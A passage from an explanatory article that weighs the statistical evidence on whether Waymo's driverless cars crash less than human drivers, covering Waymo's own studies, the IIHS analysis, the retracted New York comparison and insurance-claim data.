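The confidence intervals cover only chance variation in the number of crashes. They are calculated as if the human rate were known almost exactly, although the human injury rate depends on the 32% estimate for unreported crashes. The code multiplies the adjusted rate by the miles driven, so it counts these estimated crashes the same way as crashes that police recorded.

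Waymo acknowledges on the data hub that it is hard to put a confidence interval on the 32%, because the estimate combines several sources. A wider interval that included this uncertainty would be more realistic, but neither the study nor the hub provides one.

The authors do give an interval for the unadjusted comparison, in which the overall reduction is 71%. The printed interval for the ratio of 0.29 is 0.06 to 0.82, and recalculating it at 95% gives 0.08 to 0.75. This comparison is a severe test because it assumes that police record every injury crash between human drivers, and Waymo's overall rate is still significantly lower.

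The Phoenix result, however, is not significant without the underreporting adjustment. The human rate there falls to 1.24 and the ratio is 0.45, with a recalculated interval from 0.09 to 1.32. The difference is significant at the 95% level only if the human rate is above 1.64, which requires at least 24% of injury crashes in the Phoenix area to go unreported. The national estimate is 32%, not far above that threshold.

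With all locations combined, the difference would stop being significant only if the human crash rate were below 1.43 per million miles, which is about half the adjusted rate and a quarter below the unadjusted one.

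## Objections to the result and what later studies found

When Waymo announced the results in December 2023, it estimated 17 fewer injuries and 20 fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 17 are crashes with injuries, because the researchers did not count injured people. The figures in the paper's final version lower the estimates to 16 and 18.

The first outside reactions were favourable. In Understanding AI's *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee described the three injury crashes then known. In one, a Waymo car braked for a fallen branch in Tempe, near Phoenix, and a three-car pile-up followed. In the other two, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Even without adjusting human crash rates for unreported injuries, Lee estimated that human drivers would have had about 13 injury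 crashes over the same distance, compared with Waymo's three.

David Zuby of IIHS, who had called the research a good-faith effort, told Lee that the true human rate lies between Waymo's adjusted and unadjusted figures. Based on the figures in the final version, that would put the reduction in injury crashes between 71% and 80%.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Lee's main reservation was that fatal crashes are too rare for seven million miles to show whether driverless cars have fewer of them. Kusano and colleagues agree, and estimate that it would take hundreds of millions to billions of miles. The injury figures are not a reliable guide to deaths either. Zuby told Lee that many fatal crashes are "completely bizarre" and that automated cars may fail in ways that human drivers don't.

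Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers in avoiding such crashes. He assumed that human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same risk would have three in 300 million miles on average, and its chance of having none would be e^−3, or 5%. Waymo was then giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and at that pace it would have needed roughly 20 years to drive that far. Koopman said the company's statements that it was already saving lives were hype.

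The fleet has grown much faster than that, and by the end of June 2026 it had covered 271.3 million miles. City Journal, a magazine that supports allowing robotaxis in New York, counts two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in the first 220 million miles. One happened in San Francisco in January 2025. According to Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit cars waiting at a red light, killing someone in one of them, and that car bumped an empty Waymo. In the other crash, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist.

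Both fatal crashes count, even though nobody blamed Waymo for either death, because the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. With two fatal crashes, Koopman's method requires about 630 million miles instead of 300 million.

Some critics think Waymo's safety record already looks bad. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, a Bloomberg article, quotes Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Raifman divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven at the time by two deaths and got one death per 63.5 million miles, a higher rate than American drivers' one per about 80 million.

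This calculation has the same fault as comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. The human figure is one fatal crash per 45 million miles when counted by vehicle, as Waymo's record is. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes in 127 million miles and five in 220 million. Waymo had two in 220 million miles, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 13% of the time.

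The mileage needed to compare fatal crash rates depends on how large the true difference is. If Waymo's cars have half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, about 700 million miles would probably be enough to show it. Koopman's estimates range from 2 billion miles in Zipper's article to 1 billion in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Trent Victor told Zipper that the mileage was still too low to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

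Waymo instead groups deaths with serious injuries. Its figures to June 2026 imply 3 such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. That percentage doesn't necessarily apply to deaths alone, because two of the three crashes were apparently the fatal ones described above. In New York, by City Journal's count, about one in 13 crashes with a death or serious injury is fatal.

### The IIHS study

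Another objection is that Waymo evaluated itself. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of self-driving cars' safety. Waymo replied by pointing to the crash and location data it publishes. Zipper concluded that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disputed that conclusion.

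In July 2026, IIHS published a self-funded analysis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or the incident was too minor to count as a crash.

For each of the remaining 736 crashes, three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They always counted a crash if an airbag opened, but generally didn't if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, or all three discussed the case, and they treated every "maybe" as a yes.

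They judged 159 crashes reportable, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no driver. That is 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

The overall result is close to the 55% in the 2024 paper, but the city results differ sharply:

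| Police-reported or reportable crashes | Waymo rate (IPMM) | Human rate (IPMM) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Waymo's 2024 paper | 2.2 | 4.31 | 48% lower |
| Phoenix, IIHS study | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco, Waymo's 2024 paper | 1.7 | 5.86 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco, IIHS study | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles, IIHS study | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin, IIHS study | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

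The two studies found nearly the same crash rate for Waymo in San Francisco, so they disagree because they used different human rates. Kusano and colleagues used police records for the city alone, while the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, because federal mileage figures cover that area. Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city, where crashes are more frequent. Comparing the IIHS rate for Waymo with the city's human rate gives a reduction of 73%, so the IIHS estimate of 35% is probably too low. That estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 25 crashes, with an interval from about 4% to 58%.

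In Phoenix, the two studies' human crash rates nearly agree, but the IIHS researchers' rate for Waymo is half the rate Kusano and colleagues found. Part of the drop comes from 2024, when the cars drove most of their Phoenix miles and had fewer reportable crashes per mile than in 2023. The IIHS researchers also judged crashes from the narratives, which seems to have missed some that police dealt with. They found only 11 reportable crashes in Phoenix by the end of 2023, while Kusano and colleagues found 12 police-reported crashes there by October, over about two million fewer miles.

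The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate there could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

The IIHS study found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 80%, although the researchers did not raise the human rate to account for unreported injuries. They counted 14 injury crashes and put seven crashes of unknown severity in a separate group. If all seven involved injuries, the reduction would be about 72%.

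Empty cars also affect this result. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 had nobody inside, and 25 of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars.

Much of the data in the independent analysis came from Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the crash narratives. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Victor and other Waymo staff on the RAVE checklist.

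The narratives are the weaker part of the data. Doyeon Jang used a language model to classify the federal reports for *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the narratives. Jang attributes this to the way companies describe their crashes. Jang also judged 26.8% of crashes reportable or possibly reportable, using a similar test of what a reasonable person would report, compared with the IIHS researchers' 21.6%. If the IIHS researchers undercounted Waymo's driverless crashes in the same proportion, the 68% reduction would become about 61%.

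Neither weakness is likely to reverse the overall result, so Zipper's conclusion is hard to defend for these cities combined. At the human rate, there would have been about 203 reportable crashes over Waymo's distance. The company reported 372 driverless crashes of any size that met the study's criteria, so more than half would have to be serious enough to count as reportable for the rates to be equal. The rates would also be equal if Waymo had driven 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

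The IIHS researchers repeat the 2024 paper's caution that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a driverless service safe. The transport news site Streetsblog NYC (2026) made a similar point in its headline, calling the human standard "way too low".

### Professional drivers as the benchmark

Robotaxis mostly compete with taxi and ride-hail drivers, so some critics want to compare their crash rates with those of professional drivers. In July 2026, the advocacy group Open Plans and a Hunter College research programme led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York traffic commissioner, made this comparison. Open Plans' announcement, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, put Waymo's national rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at one and a half times that of New York's for-hire vehicles, and its rate of all injury crashes 67% below theirs.

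The severe-crash result came from 3 Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion miles. Nelson's method gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 5.2 for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the for-hire rate. The report's authors acknowledged that the two rates might be comparable, but still led with Waymo's higher rate.

City Journal found a more basic problem with the definitions. The for-hire count included only critical injuries, those that threatened life or were likely to cause long-term disability, so the for-hire fleet appeared to have only 16 crashes with a death or serious injury, 15 of them fatal. As a rough correction, if for-hire vehicles had the same mix of severe and fatal crashes as the whole city, the count would be about 190, and Waymo's rate would be roughly an eighth of theirs.

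The authors retracted the safety analysis within weeks, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to the editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. In their revised report, Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes with a death or serious injury than New York's for-hire vehicles, according to Nessen (2026), *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. Victor said Waymo was glad that the researchers had corrected the report. Schwartz told Nessen that there were "still problems", but that he expected the cars to become clearly safer than professional drivers at some point.

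The revised analysis still compares Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York. Waymo objected to this kind of extrapolation when the result was unfavourable, and the same objection applies to the revised result, which is favourable.

It is also unclear whether professional drivers are a stricter benchmark. Open Plans called for-hire vehicles 14 times safer than the average driver, but that figure relied on the mismatched definitions. According to City Journal, the same report showed that Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than other New York drivers. Waymo says no public data cover ride-hail crashes and mileage well enough for a regular comparison.

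Open Plans' objection about empty driving is stronger. In its July announcement, the group estimated that Waymo's cars in California drive 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 1.49 for New York's ride-hail cars. Waymo's cars would therefore drive about 15% more to carry passengers the same distance. Adjusting for this lowers the reduction in injury crashes from 62% to about 56%.

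### Insurance claims and later crash data

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, took part in two studies that used liability claims instead of police reports. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims against Waymo and 76% fewer property damage claims than against human drivers. Lee noted that human drivers would have had more than three injury claims on average over that distance, so if Waymo had the same rate, the chance of it having no injury claims would be less than 5%.

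The second study covered 25 million miles. According to Waymo, property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the difference.

Swiss Re supplied the human claims data, but Waymo employees, including Victor, co-wrote both studies, and the mileage was Waymo's. Liability claims are also a narrower measure than crash rates, because there will usually be no claim against Waymo if another driver runs into a stationary Waymo car.

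In 2025, Kusano, Victor and four Waymo colleagues extended the crash comparison to 56.7 million miles, again analyzing their own company's mileage. They adjusted the human rates for the parts of each city where the cars drove most. This partly answers the objection about routes, but not the one about time of day. They also had enough crashes to compare 11 types separately. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists.

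Jang's study doesn't depend on Waymo's mileage, because it compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share was 23% to 46% as large, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56% as large. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. These patterns fit Waymo's results, but they can't show that the cars crash less often. The study also relies on company narratives, and the model used to classify crash types was correct in only 74% of the cases Jang could check.

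The latest figures on Waymo's data hub cover 271.3 million miles, 38 times the distance in the original study. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. This is a reduction of 82%, or about 180 crashes instead of just over 1,000. The reductions in Phoenix and San Francisco are 71% and 90%, close to the original 69% and 90%. Waymo has since changed the human crash rates it uses for comparison, but with the original rates the reductions would still be 69% and 88%.

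This stability matters because Waymo often updates its software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad update could suddenly make the cars dangerous. The later data show no lasting deterioration across many updates, but the next update could still introduce a fault.

Two other objections are that the result relies on an estimate of unreported human crashes and that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, with no one inside to be injured. Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo doesn't adjust this comparison for unreported crashes, and it says its cars' airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, so neither objection can easily explain a difference that large.

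The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the expected 169. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo produced all the figures on the hub, including the mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger recommend that the federal government require every company to report its mileage by month and location, which would also make it possible to calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's competitors for the first time.
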